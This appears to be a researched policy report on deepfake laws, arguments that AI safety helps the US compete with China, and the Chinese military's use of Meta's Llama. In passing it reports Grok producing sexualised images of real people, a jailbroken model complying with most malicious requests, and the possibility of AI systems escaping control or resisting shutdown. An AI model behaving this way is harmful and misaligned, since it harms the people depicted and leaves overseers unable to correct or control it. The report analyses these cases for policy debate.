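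Studies after the votes found much less damage than campaigners had feared. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton examined 78 cases of AI use in the 2024 elections, collected by Wired magazine. Half involved no intent to deceive, such as a candidate using AI to translate a speech. They judged that people could have made most of the deceptive content cheaply without AI, which is the marginal-risk argument again. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the election-related and political misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the major elections.

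These studies have limits, since researchers cannot count fakes that spread only in private messages, and Meta was reporting on its own platforms. But nobody has shown that a deepfake changed the result of a major election in 2024. The campaigners' own figures should have made them cautious, because the press release for Critch's letter said that 98% of deepfake videos online were pornographic.

### Which laws passed, and whom they bind

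The main American result was the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025 after almost unanimous support from both parties. It makes publishing intimate images without consent a federal crime, including AI-generated ones. Platforms must also remove such images, and any copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains how victims can report platforms that fail to do so. The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026, according to Newsroom America. The law applies to people who publish the images and sites that host them, but it places no duties on the company whose model generated them.

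Britain chose a similar approach. In May 2024 Viscount Camrose, a Conservative minister, told the House of Lords that the government was not considering a ban on general AI software that can be used in part to make deepfakes. He said it might act against a "middle layer" of tools that make deepfakes much easier to produce, according to Parallel Parliament's *Deepfakes* (2024). The government had announced an offence of creating sexually explicit deepfakes a month earlier, but the bill containing it fell when the prime minister called an election.

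Under Labour, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to create or request an intimate image of an adult without consent. Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge, who had introduced her own bill to create the offence, was on ControlAI's list of supporters. Victims' groups had been campaigning on image abuse for years, so ControlAI can claim only a small share of the credit.

The Grok scandal showed that these laws had left out developers' liability. Around the end of 2025, people discovered that Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI had built into X, would undress real people, including children, or put them in bikinis on request. According to Techdirt, Musk at first joined in the joke. In January 2026 X warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would suffer the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. Leahy had said the industry would blame users in this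 way. In July xAI sued one of its users, while people who appeared in the images were suing xAI. The cases against xAI might establish developers' liability without any new law.

Ofcom opened an investigation into X that January and could fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates in October. The investigation concerns X's duties as a platform and covers Grok largely because the same company runs both. Ofcom would find it much harder to act against a developer that published an image model but hosted nothing.

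Minnesota went further with a law that bans AI "nudification" technology and allows penalties of $500,000 per violation. It took effect on 1 August 2026. xAI had sued a few days earlier, with the support of the US Justice Department, arguing that the ban violated the constitutional right to free speech. Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law and described its ban on providing the tools as a direct response to the harms of the new technology (Klasfeld, *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*, 2026). Four weeks later an appeals court temporarily blocked it (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026).

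Legislators imposed a ban on the makers of AI tools in only one state. The law was in force for about two months, and it covers a single use of the technology. If a court upheld the ban, it would set a useful precedent for safety groups by accepting that a state can hold AI companies responsible for what their products generate, but it would not be accepting that a state can require tests before release.

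### Did the new allies go on to support action on catastrophic risk?

The best evidence that deepfakes worked as a bridge issue, bringing AI safety groups new allies, comes from California. The National Organization for Women and SAG-AFTRA joined the deepfake coalition in February 2024. Later that year both lobbied for SB 1047, a bill on mass casualties that had little to do with their usual work. SAG-AFTRA might have supported the bill in any case, because actors had their own reasons to distrust AI companies. Encode Justice was also in the coalition and co-sponsored the bill, but it had worked with the Future of Life Institute since 2023 and was not a new ally.

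The evidence from Britain is thinner. The Welsh MP Ben Lake endorsed the deepfake campaign and later gave a speech on the dangers of superintelligence. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, also supported both causes, but he had worked on nuclear risk for years, so the deepfake campaign was probably not what interested him in catastrophic risk. A commenter on *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, looked up five MPs who had backed ControlAI's later campaign on superintelligence and found remarks on the subject only from Lake. For the others, the commenter found either nothing or remarks about deepfakes, Grok and the climate effects of data centres. The sample is small, but it suggests that an MP can sign a statement about extinction and keep working on the harms that constituents complain about.

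### Objections about speech and motives

Critics of deepfake laws worry that a ban wide enough to work will also forbid lawful expression. Mike Masnick of Techdirt thinks nudification apps deserve contempt, but he called Minnesota's ban "ridiculously overbroad and pretty clearly unconstitutional". He added that the ban lets Musk pose as a martyr for free speech. The objection that bans are too broad is stronger against duties on developers than against penalties for users, because a cautious company will block many harmless images to avoid one illegal one.

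Miotti and Wasil had replied to this in advance. American courts already allow laws against defamation and copyright infringement, with exceptions for parody, journalism and honest mistakes about public officials, and the two thought legislators could write similar exceptions for deepfakes. But their definition makes this harder than they suggest. It covers only fakes that a reasonable person would mistake for real, so a label might take a sexual image outside it, yet they reject labels as a remedy because a labelled image still hurts the woman in it. The campaign's statement for MPs drops the test of realism, so it covers labelled images but loses the clearest protection for satire.

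Other critics came from within the AI safety movement. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called ControlAI's campaign misleading and guessed that the group had run it in bad faith to slow AI down. Setting aside the risk of extinction, he wrote, heavily regulating AI because of deepfakes would be "a really bad idea". The post's author, who devised ControlAI's later plan, denied that the campaign had misled anyone and said that most people see nonconsensual sexual images as a serious wrong whatever they think about extinction. But in the post, the author also described the deepfake work as one of several short campaigns that ControlAI ran "to get things going funding-wise", and argued that groups which fear extinction should say so.

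Habryka had a point about the statistics. ControlAI said sexual deepfakes had increased by more than 400% between 2022 and 2023, while the press release for Critch's letter cited a 400% increase in all deepfakes between 2019 and 2023. The claim that deepfake fraud had risen by 3,000% came from Onfido, a company that sells identity checks. A percentage increase also means little without the starting number. The campaigners did not need these figures, because the harm to the girls in New Jersey was clear.

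Leahy explained the strategy in a Time interview during ControlAI's campaign, which makes the charge of bad faith harder to sustain. But the statement that ControlAI asked legislators to endorse mentions only sexual imagery, fraud and threats to democracy. An MP who had not read the interview could have signed the statement without knowing that some of its backers saw deepfakes as a first step towards limits on AI itself.

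## Does making AI safer help the United States compete with China?

Campaigners against deepfakes looked for allies among people who already feared the everyday harms of AI. Other advocates approached officials whose main worry was China, and told them that safety measures would help the United States stay ahead. Their argument combines five claims:

- Companies that guard their models well can stop China from stealing them.
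- Export controls on advanced chips preserve an American lead.
- A lead gives American developers time to make their systems safe.
- Customers and armed forces adopt reliable systems faster.
- Safety rules cost too little to lose the race.

The evidence for these claims varies a good deal, and someone can accept one without accepting the next. For example, a government could secure its laboratories, gain a two-year lead and spend all of that time on building faster rather than on making AI safer.

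### Three strategies for staying ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the case at length in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he predicted that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He compared this to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. The coalition's weapons were twenty or thirty years ahead of Iraq's, and he thought a country with AI systems doing the work of billions of scientists could gain a lead that large within a few years.

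Aschenbrenner also feared that people would lose control of such systems, and he saw a lead as the answer to both dangers. A country two years ahead could pause development for six months at a critical moment, or move much of its computing power to safety research. He called this "cashing in" part of the lead. A country only two months ahead would have to keep racing. He thought a safety treaty with China was fanciful, because each side would gain too much by breaking it.

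In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies. The members would secure their chip supply, build powerful AI quickly and keep the best chips from their adversaries. They would use AI to gain military superiority and share its benefits with countries that supported them, until even their rivals would do better by joining than by competing.

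Amodei wanted the lead mostly to protect democracy, and his company, Anthropic, later added a safety reason. In *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, Anthropic warned that if Chinese laboratories caught up, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models without careful tests, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

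In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubted that any country could safely win such a race. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. They rejected a "Manhattan Project" for AI, which, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had urged in 2024. Such a project would need huge, conspicuous sites, and they did not expect China to stand by while the United States built something that could dominate it.

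### How deterrence by sabotage would work

Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed instead that the great powers deter each other by threatening sabotage. They named this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

The reasoning starts with a fear most governments would share. A rival with the only superintelligence might dominate everyone else, and a rival that lost control of one might endanger everyone, including its own allies. Governments can also act on this fear, because the data centres that train frontier models are too large and hot to hide easily and depend on a fragile supply of chips. A government that tries to build superintelligence alone should therefore expect others to disrupt the project, which gives it less reason to try.

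The threats would escalate from spying to covert sabotage, such as having hackers or insiders spoil a training run. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants would come next, and physical attacks on data centres would be close to the last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted governments to explain these steps to each other in advance, build data centres away from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody mistook ordinary commercial work for a bid for dominance. The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human researchers.

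Romney's bill barred its review office from requiring tests for loss of control. Under MAIM, by contrast, loss of control is one of the main reasons for a rival to intervene, so the strategy frames AI risk as a security issue while keeping the original concern.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja answered several critics who doubted that threats of sabotage would work. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney questioned whether either country could gain a decisive advantage, since the United States and China were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that recursion, in which AI does AI research, could turn a small lead into a very large one. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues argued that the threat might not stop a determined rival, because a government that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project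 is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that such a rival would still be slowed by having to spend heavily on protecting its data centres. Slowing a rival is a more modest goal than preventing superintelligence, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also concludes that deterrence would probably slow progress but not halt it for good.

Deterrence could also become more dangerous over time. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if governments made their AI projects resistant to hacking and other sabotage, they could threaten each other only with missile strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that mistakes and poor intelligence could lead to war, but think that any race to superintelligence carries those risks and that agreed steps would reduce them. No government has adopted the scheme, so there is no record to judge it by.

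### Can laboratories stop China from stealing their models?

A thief could steal an AI company's model weights and its research methods. In another chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner argued that protecting the methods was more urgent in 2024, because researchers were already working out the techniques that later systems would use. He estimated that keeping the methods secret could be worth as much to the United States as having ten to a hundred times more computing power.

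He answered the objection that security slows research by arguing that if strict precautions slowed American laboratories by 10%, they would still keep 90% of their progress as a national advantage, whereas they would keep none if China stole everything at once. He did not expect companies to take enough precautions voluntarily, because each company bears the delay alone while the whole country benefits.

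Protection against a determined government would take far more than ordinary corporate security. Aschenbrenner's list includes data centres cut off from outside networks, guards like those at secure military bases, security clearances for staff and researchers working in sealed rooms. A RAND report found that stopping a well-resourced state from stealing model weights may be impossible without government help, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes the necessary security in its subtitle as "never seen before". It opens with Los Alamos, the secret town where the United States built the atomic bomb and where the physicist Klaus Fuchs still managed to pass the design to the Soviet Union.

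Hendrycks and colleagues think security good enough to stop a superpower is implausible. It might also be undesirable under their strategy, because deterrence depends on each side being able to disrupt the other's projects. Aschenbrenner wanted to remove that vulnerability. Both would keep model weights away from terrorists, but they give officials contradictory advice about stopping Chinese spies.

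*Implications of the AI Security Gap* warns that precautions strong enough to keep out state attackers would greatly slow research on safety as well as on capabilities. Better security also cannot prevent distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this to American models on a large scale. It is an interested party, since it sells the models in question, but distillation requires only access to a model's answers, which any company with paying customers has to provide.

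So better security would stop many thieves and probably delay China, but it could not guarantee a lead.

### Do export controls on chips preserve a lead?

The United States has a clear lead in computing power. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Anthropic cites a similar analysis that puts Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

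Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimated that it had about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Huawei site has the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a figure that Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects will rise to 141,000 in early 2028.

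The US lead in chips has not produced an equally large lead in models. In spring 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but that the United States would keep its advantage in total computing power. Chinese models did not catch up that soon, but they stayed close. In the newsletter *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, Parekh (2026) estimates that the gap was three to six months until recently.

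Chinese companies kept up partly by getting around the controls. They smuggled Nvidia chips, trained on the output of American models, and rented chips in data centres abroad. The Russian trade site ServerNews (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported that in 2026 they had access to rented foreign computing power equal to about a million H100s. That is about twelve times the capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. The report included a forecast that the rented capacity would equal 2.8 million H100s by the end of 2027.

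Parekh writes that Washington and the American laboratories acted against all three practices at once in November 2026. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may now fall up to nine months behind. If they do, that will be better evidence that controls can preserve a lead in models, and that the controls have to cover rented chips and model outputs as well as shipments.

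Washington has also loosened the rules at times, and in January 2026 it was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. Amodei said this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

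Opponents of the controls argue that they push China to make its own chips. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) describes Chinese responses that included a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund and limits on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking. Anthropic replies that China's main programmes for chip independence began years before the controls. Both points seem right, because the state already wanted chip independence and the controls gave Chinese chipmakers more customers. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI laboratories, would probably prefer the strongest Nvidia chips but cannot legally buy them. It is planning a large order from Huawei, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

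More customers will not quickly make Huawei competitive with Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Nvidia in 2028 to have eleven times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei, and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte of this essential component of AI chips. Huawei would then produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia. The export controls may well be helping China towards chip independence in the 2030s, but not soon.

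### What safety rules cost

Scott Alexander estimated the cost of AI safety rules in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He started from the estimate that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, then considered the rules under discussion, chiefly California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. By his summary, the largest developers would have to publish safety policies, avoid retaliating against whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government about any that could.

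Alexander put the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run such tests, at $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work and guessed that GPT-6, then unreleased, would cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train. The tests would add at most 0.1% to that cost. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total to about 1%. He added another 1% for the rules he expected next, such as outside audits and location checks on chips. An American company that could have trained a model 10 times bigger than China's best could then train one about 9.8 times bigger (10 ÷ 1.02).

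He also estimated that a tenfold advantage in computing power was worth one to two years. If each doubling of computing power is worth the same amount of time, the time lost is that lead multiplied by 0.0086 (log(1.02) ÷ log(10)), or about three to six days. The table applies the same calculation to larger changes.

| Change | American advantage afterwards | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Rules add 2% to training costs | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
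| Rules add 10% | 9.1 times | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Ten sets of rules add 10% each | 3.9 times | 5 to 10 months |
| Unrestricted chip sales cut the advantage to double | 2 times | 8 to 17 months |

Alexander himself mentioned the case of ten sets of rules as something that might tip a close race. The last row uses a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of what would happen if Nvidia could sell its better chips to China. By this rough method, a decision about chip exports matters far more than the state laws he was defending.

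His estimate relies on a guess about GPT-6's cost. If a training run cost $1 billion, $25 million of tests would add 2.5% rather than 0.1%. A tenfold advantage in chips also produced a lead of much less than a year or two, since Chinese models were three to six months behind. Adding 2% to costs would still shorten that lead by only a day or two, but the review in Romney's bill could have taken 90 days, which is half or more of it. A company could have gone on training its next model in the meantime, though.

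Alexander defended only rules about dangerous models. He worried much more about Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which he said would require schools, hospitals and businesses to assess their AI systems for discrimination every year. He thought such rules could slow the everyday use of AI, where China is strongest. This argument would not reassure critics such as Deborah Raji, because it defends rules about future catastrophes partly by conceding that rules about present harms may be too expensive.

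### Would anyone spend a lead on safety?

Aschenbrenner's six-month pause would delay AI development far longer than Alexander's few days. Alexander was estimating the burden of tests and paperwork for current models, while Aschenbrenner expected much harder problems later. So advocates cannot offer both as the same reassurance. Developers need a long lead to make room for safety work only if that work becomes much more burdensome, and then the figure of 1% or 2% no longer applies.

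The American lead has also been too short for his plan. A six-month pause would have used up all of a three-to-six-month lead and two-thirds of a nine-month lead.

Even if the United States had a longer lead over China, a company deciding whether to pause would look at its nearest competitor, which is probably American. If OpenAI is a month ahead of Google, a two-year American lead over China gives it little room to pause. The Gladstone report attributed the danger to competition between laboratories, and that competition would continue unless the government coordinated the companies.

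Marsh described what coordination might involve in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In a plan he called "burn the lead", the government would build a lead of at least a year, sabotage rival projects that refused to cooperate, and use the extra time to have AI systems solve the problem of controlling later ones. He thought a race between private companies with little oversight was more likely. He preferred an agreement between the United States and China to slow down, which he thought would at least halve the risk of a catastrophe compared with burning the lead.

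In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called Amodei's strategy fundamentally flawed and against American interests. He argued mainly that developers were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the first country to build it would probably lose control of it. Aschenbrenner would answer that China might build it anyway, with less caution. The two men disagree mainly about how hard AGI would be to control and whether China would keep a treaty.

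Amodei's critics also question whether the democracies deserve the lead. Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, called his view of international relations "shockingly simplistic" because it divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. Aschenbrenner had made a more careful case for wanting democracies to lead, arguing that nobody knows which values are right and that democracies can correct their mistakes.

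It is also unclear whether an American lead would make China more willing to negotiate. Anthropic expects talks on safety to go best when the United States is far ahead. Marsh agrees if China is the reluctant side, but thinks a United States confident of winning might see no need for a deal.

### Do people adopt reliable systems faster?

The claim about adoption matters because a better model is of little use if nobody builds anything with it. China has made wide use of AI a national goal. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes the "AI Plus" programme, which aims to bring AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government. Anthropic treats adoption as a separate area of competition, and warns that the low, subsidised prices of Chinese models could make up for their lower quality.

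American models seem safer in some respects. Anthropic cites a government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic also says that large companies use Chinese open models less than closed frontier ones. But this does not show that they chose the American models for their safety, because buyers also care about quality, price and where their data goes, and the American models were better too.

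"Reliable" here covers both accuracy and safety from catastrophic risks. A hospital wants a system that reads scans correctly and does not invent results, but it has little reason to care whether the same model would help somebody make a virus, or whether a much more powerful successor would resist being shut down. Customers will probably pay for accuracy without any new law, so the claim gives little support to rules about catastrophic risk. It applies better to AI agents that act on their own, because a company will hesitate to give its accounts or passwords to a system that ignores instructions.

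### Why industry draws the opposite conclusion

Many people in the industry also believe that the United States must beat China, and conclude that the government should leave AI companies alone. Alexander gives the example of David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, who opposed safety regulation and also questioned the controls on chip sales. Alexander argued that if the race with China is too urgent to accept a 1% cost for safety regulation, it is also too urgent to sell China the chips that give the United States most of its advantage.

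Supporters of chip sales said that scarcity would force Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Alexander asked them whether the United States should adopt much stricter safety rules to make its own engineers more efficient, and reported that they lost interest in the argument. Another argument against safety rules is that small ones lead to larger ones, so opponents should stop them early. Alexander accepted that much stricter rules might one day slow American companies, perhaps in the 2030s when China has enough chips of its own, but said this was no reason to describe the existing rules as a threat.

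Commercial interests explain some of the disagreement. Export controls reduce Nvidia's sales and weaken Anthropic's competitors, so each company has a reason to believe its own strategy is good for the country. Werner accused the leading laboratories of using China to win government support and avoid unwanted rules. She pointed to an article by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in which "we" seemed to mean both Altman and the United States. Safety advocates take a risk in relying on the China argument, because companies can easily use it against regulation.

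### Which policies survive without the race

Some measures make sense even to people who do not think the United States is in a race, or do not want it to be.

| Policy | Reason for those who want to beat China | Reason for those who reject the race |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding model weights | Slows Chinese theft | Keeps weights from terrorists and helps to contain a system that escapes |
| Registering chips and checking their location | Exposes smuggling | Lets countries verify a treaty |
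| Safety tests for the largest models | Cost little of the lead | Find dangerous abilities, whoever is ahead |
| Export controls on chips | Preserve the lead | Few, unless a treaty follows |
| A national project to build AGI | Pools computing power | None, since it provokes rivals and concentrates power |

Werner wanted less talk of competition but still thought that protecting weights was essential. The case for going beyond ordinary security is weaker. Marsh worried that laboratories secure enough to keep out foreign governments might hide an intelligence explosion from everyone else. Such security might also encourage companies to move faster, because a company has less reason to push ahead if it expects rivals to copy its work immediately.

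Marsh was most confident about two measures on chips. The first is a registry of where advanced chips are and who owns them. Intelligence agencies could begin it without a treaty because large data centres are easy to find. The second is a tested way to convert a data centre so that its owner can run approved models but not train new ones. Companies would then keep most of their income during a pause and have less reason to lobby against it.

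Hendrycks and colleagues also want chips that report their location, as part of their plan to keep AI from terrorists and hostile states. Marsh was unsure whether ordinary export controls help, since they encourage smuggling, which makes chips harder to count, and help create a Chinese chip industry that Washington cannot monitor. He was more interested in letting China buy chips with verification built in. People who want a treaty and people who want to beat China can both support location checks, but they would probably disagree about selling China those chips.

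## What did the reports of Chinese military use of Meta's Llama show about open weights?

While Washington was limiting sales of advanced AI chips to China, anyone there could download the weights of Meta's Llama models for free. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had turned a Llama model into a military chatbot called ChatBIT. Opponents of open weights, who had mostly relied on forecasts, could now cite an actual case. But the chatbot was weak, and its makers could probably have built it with a Chinese model. By 2026 the congressional committee that had taken up the story wanted more American open models.

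### The paper behind the story

*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), published on 1 November, described a June 2024 paper by six Chinese researchers. Two of them worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The other four, including the lead author, were at two civilian universities, the Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University.

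Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, wanted a system for open-source intelligence, which is intelligence drawn from public material such as news sites and is unrelated to open-source software. They said existing language models made up too much to be trusted with this work, so they fine-tuned a Meta model with 13 billion parameters on about 100,000 dialogue records they had collected online. Fine-tuning gives a finished model extra training on specialised examples, at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training.

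Pomfret and Pang identified ChatBIT's base model as Llama 2 13B and dated its release to February 2023, but Meta released the first LLaMA that month and Llama 2 in July. Zhang and colleagues call their base model LLaMA-13B in their abstract, so they probably used the first version. Meta had offered that version only to researchers who applied for it, but the weights leaked online within about a week. If ChatBIT was built on the first LLaMA, the case is partly about Meta's failure to keep its weights restricted.

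Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that ChatBIT's 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train most models. Her comparison was a little unfair, because those trillions go into training a model from scratch, and fine-tuning takes far less data. The makers of Vicuna-13B, a chatbot also built on LLaMA, used about 70,000 conversations and spent around $300. The small dataset means that most of ChatBIT's ability came from Meta's model, which was already old, but it doesn't prove that ChatBIT was useless.

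Sunny Cheung studies Chinese technology at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. In *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, Cheung (2024) reports that ChatBIT correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory, which is public information, when Vicuna got it wrong. The researchers behind ChatBIT hoped that later versions would help with strategic planning and command decisions, but Reuters could not establish whether anyone had put the chatbot into service.

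### Where the figure of 90% came from

Pomfret and Pang reported that ChatBIT outperformed some other models that were "roughly 90% as capable" as ChatGPT-4. Many readers came away believing that the Chinese army had a chatbot 90% as good as GPT-4. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta’s open-source Llama model* applied the figure to ChatBIT itself in its headline.

Cheung traces the 90% to Vicuna, the chatbot that Zhang and colleagues had used for comparison. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) explains the figure. The chatbot's makers, a group of academics and students, put 80 questions to several chatbots and had GPT-4 mark each answer out of ten. Vicuna's answers earned 638 points, 92% of ChatGPT's 693. GPT-4 did not compete. The makers called the exercise "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging answers on coding and mathematics.

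A percentage like this means little without knowing the task. In the same test, LLaMA-13B, which had no training in conversation and could barely hold one, scored 513 points, 74% of Vicuna's 694. The gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT might have been much wider if the 80 questions had been harder.

Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with Vicuna on military questions using BLEU and ROUGE scores, which measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. ChatBIT scored between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher. The scores don't measure whether an answer is true, and a wrong answer can repeat most of the words of a right one. ChatBIT had also been trained on military dialogues, while Vicuna had not, so its makers could have expected at least a small lead. The comparison doesn't show how ChatBIT would perform against GPT-4.

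China's military and security services were interested in Llama for more than ChatBIT. Cheung found that engineers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned arms maker, had used Llama 2 to help choose radar-jamming tactics in simulated air combat. They reported improvements of 25% to 31% in the simulation's own scores. Researchers at another arms maker, Norinco, explored using it to control simulated troops, and police in Zhejiang province were studying its use for summarising reports and predicting incidents. All of this was research, but it seems to support the case against open weights more strongly than ChatBIT does.

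### Meta's replies and its offer to the Pentagon

Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy, which prohibits military use and espionage. It also dismissed the importance of "a single, and outdated, version" of an American model when China was already investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. According to Meyer's Fortune column *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (2024), the company added that Chinese firms were releasing open models at least as fast as American firms.

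The first reply amounts to an admission that Meta had a rule it could not enforce. The third is much better than the other two because it is about what the Chinese researchers would have used if Llama had not existed.

On 4 November, three days after the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) that Oracle was using Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents and Scale AI was adapting it for planning operations and finding adversaries' weaknesses. Meyer thought the announcement was probably not a response to the ChatBIT story, because Meta could hardly have signed up so many partners in a few days, but he saw it as an answer to the general suspicion that open models help China.

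Clegg used China as an argument for open weights. He expected one open standard for AI to spread around the world, as the operating systems Linux and Android had, whether or not the United States took part. Factories, banks and governments would then build on it. He wanted that standard to be American, and warned that China was investing heavily in its own open models.

Others had made similar arguments. Sexton's *Open-Source AI is a National Security Imperative*, written for the think tank Third Way, concluded that open models could help balance security with innovation. An article in Just Security pointed out that nearly every digital service already depends on openly released software, and said open models would bring many of the same benefits to AI.

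### Testing the argument for closed weights

The case that people drew from ChatBIT against open weights runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can recall a model's weights after publication.
2. A licence does not restrain a foreign army.
3. So when an American company publishes a powerful model, China's army can use it.
4. The army gains something that it could not otherwise have had.
5. That gain does more harm than openness does good.
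6. So American companies should keep the weights of powerful models secret.

Hardly anyone disputes that publishing a model's weights is permanent. Even the companies that signed Microsoft's 2026 open letter in favour of open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, accept that a developer loses control of a model on release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

The point about licences also holds. Cheung calls Meta's restrictions "paper tigers", and a Chinese officer seems unlikely to worry about a breach of contract. A licence still influences companies with lawyers and American customers, but it does not deter the military users in these reports.

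Keeping weights closed would make it harder for the PLA to use American models, though not impossible. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study of Chinese military patents and purchasing records by the security company Recorded Future, found that an institute of the Academy of Military Science applied in June 2024 for a patent on a method that involved OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model. A shipbuilding institute already under American export restrictions asked for a tool that probably relied on OpenAI's technology. OpenAI can look for such customers and cut them off, but Meta can't do anything about a copy of Llama on a Chinese server.

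The claim that Llama gave the Chinese army something it could not otherwise have had is weak. Researchers had judged biological and cyber misuse by marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what is already available, and ChatBIT does badly on that test. In December 2024 Geng Guotong, who co-wrote the ChatBIT paper, was among the applicants for a patent on a similar tool. The applicants named Llama as a possible base, along with the European-led BLOOM and three Chinese models, ChatGLM, Qwen and one from Baichuan. Norinco's research academy based its own military intelligence model on ChatGLM. A contractor called DataExa used ChatGLM for its military chatbot as early as November 2023.

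The PLA seems to have quickly adopted DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models after their release in December 2024 and January 2025. By late May 2025, Haver had counted more than 150 references to DeepSeek in military purchasing documents, although some documents appeared more than once. Mentions in patents and tenders do not prove use, and contractors have reason to exaggerate. Still, Llama seems to have been one convenient choice among several.

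Supporters of closed weights have two good answers. First, Chinese researchers had fewer good models to choose from when LLaMA appeared in early 2023, so it may have saved them some time. Second, The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* mentions a New York Times report that Chinese companies had caught up partly by using Western open-source tools. If so, Meta's releases may have helped the PLA much more through the Chinese AI industry than through ChatBIT. Nobody has measured that help, and it would be difficult to separate from what Chinese engineers learned from published research.

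The size of the PLA's gain depends on how far behind Chinese developers are. If they trail the best American models by g months, and an American company publishes a model that trails the best by d months, Chinese developers would match the published model on their own in about g − d months. In July 2026 Representative Michael McCaul put the Chinese lag at three to five months, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026). If the true figure is four, publishing the best American model would give the PLA a gain of four months, and publishing one that is six months behind would give it nothing new.

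This calculation is crude because it ignores how models differ in particular skills and running costs, and it assumes that Chinese companies will keep publishing their best work. But it explains why the case against publishing is strong for the most advanced models and weak for the rest. ChatBIT's base model had been available for well over a year when the paper came out.

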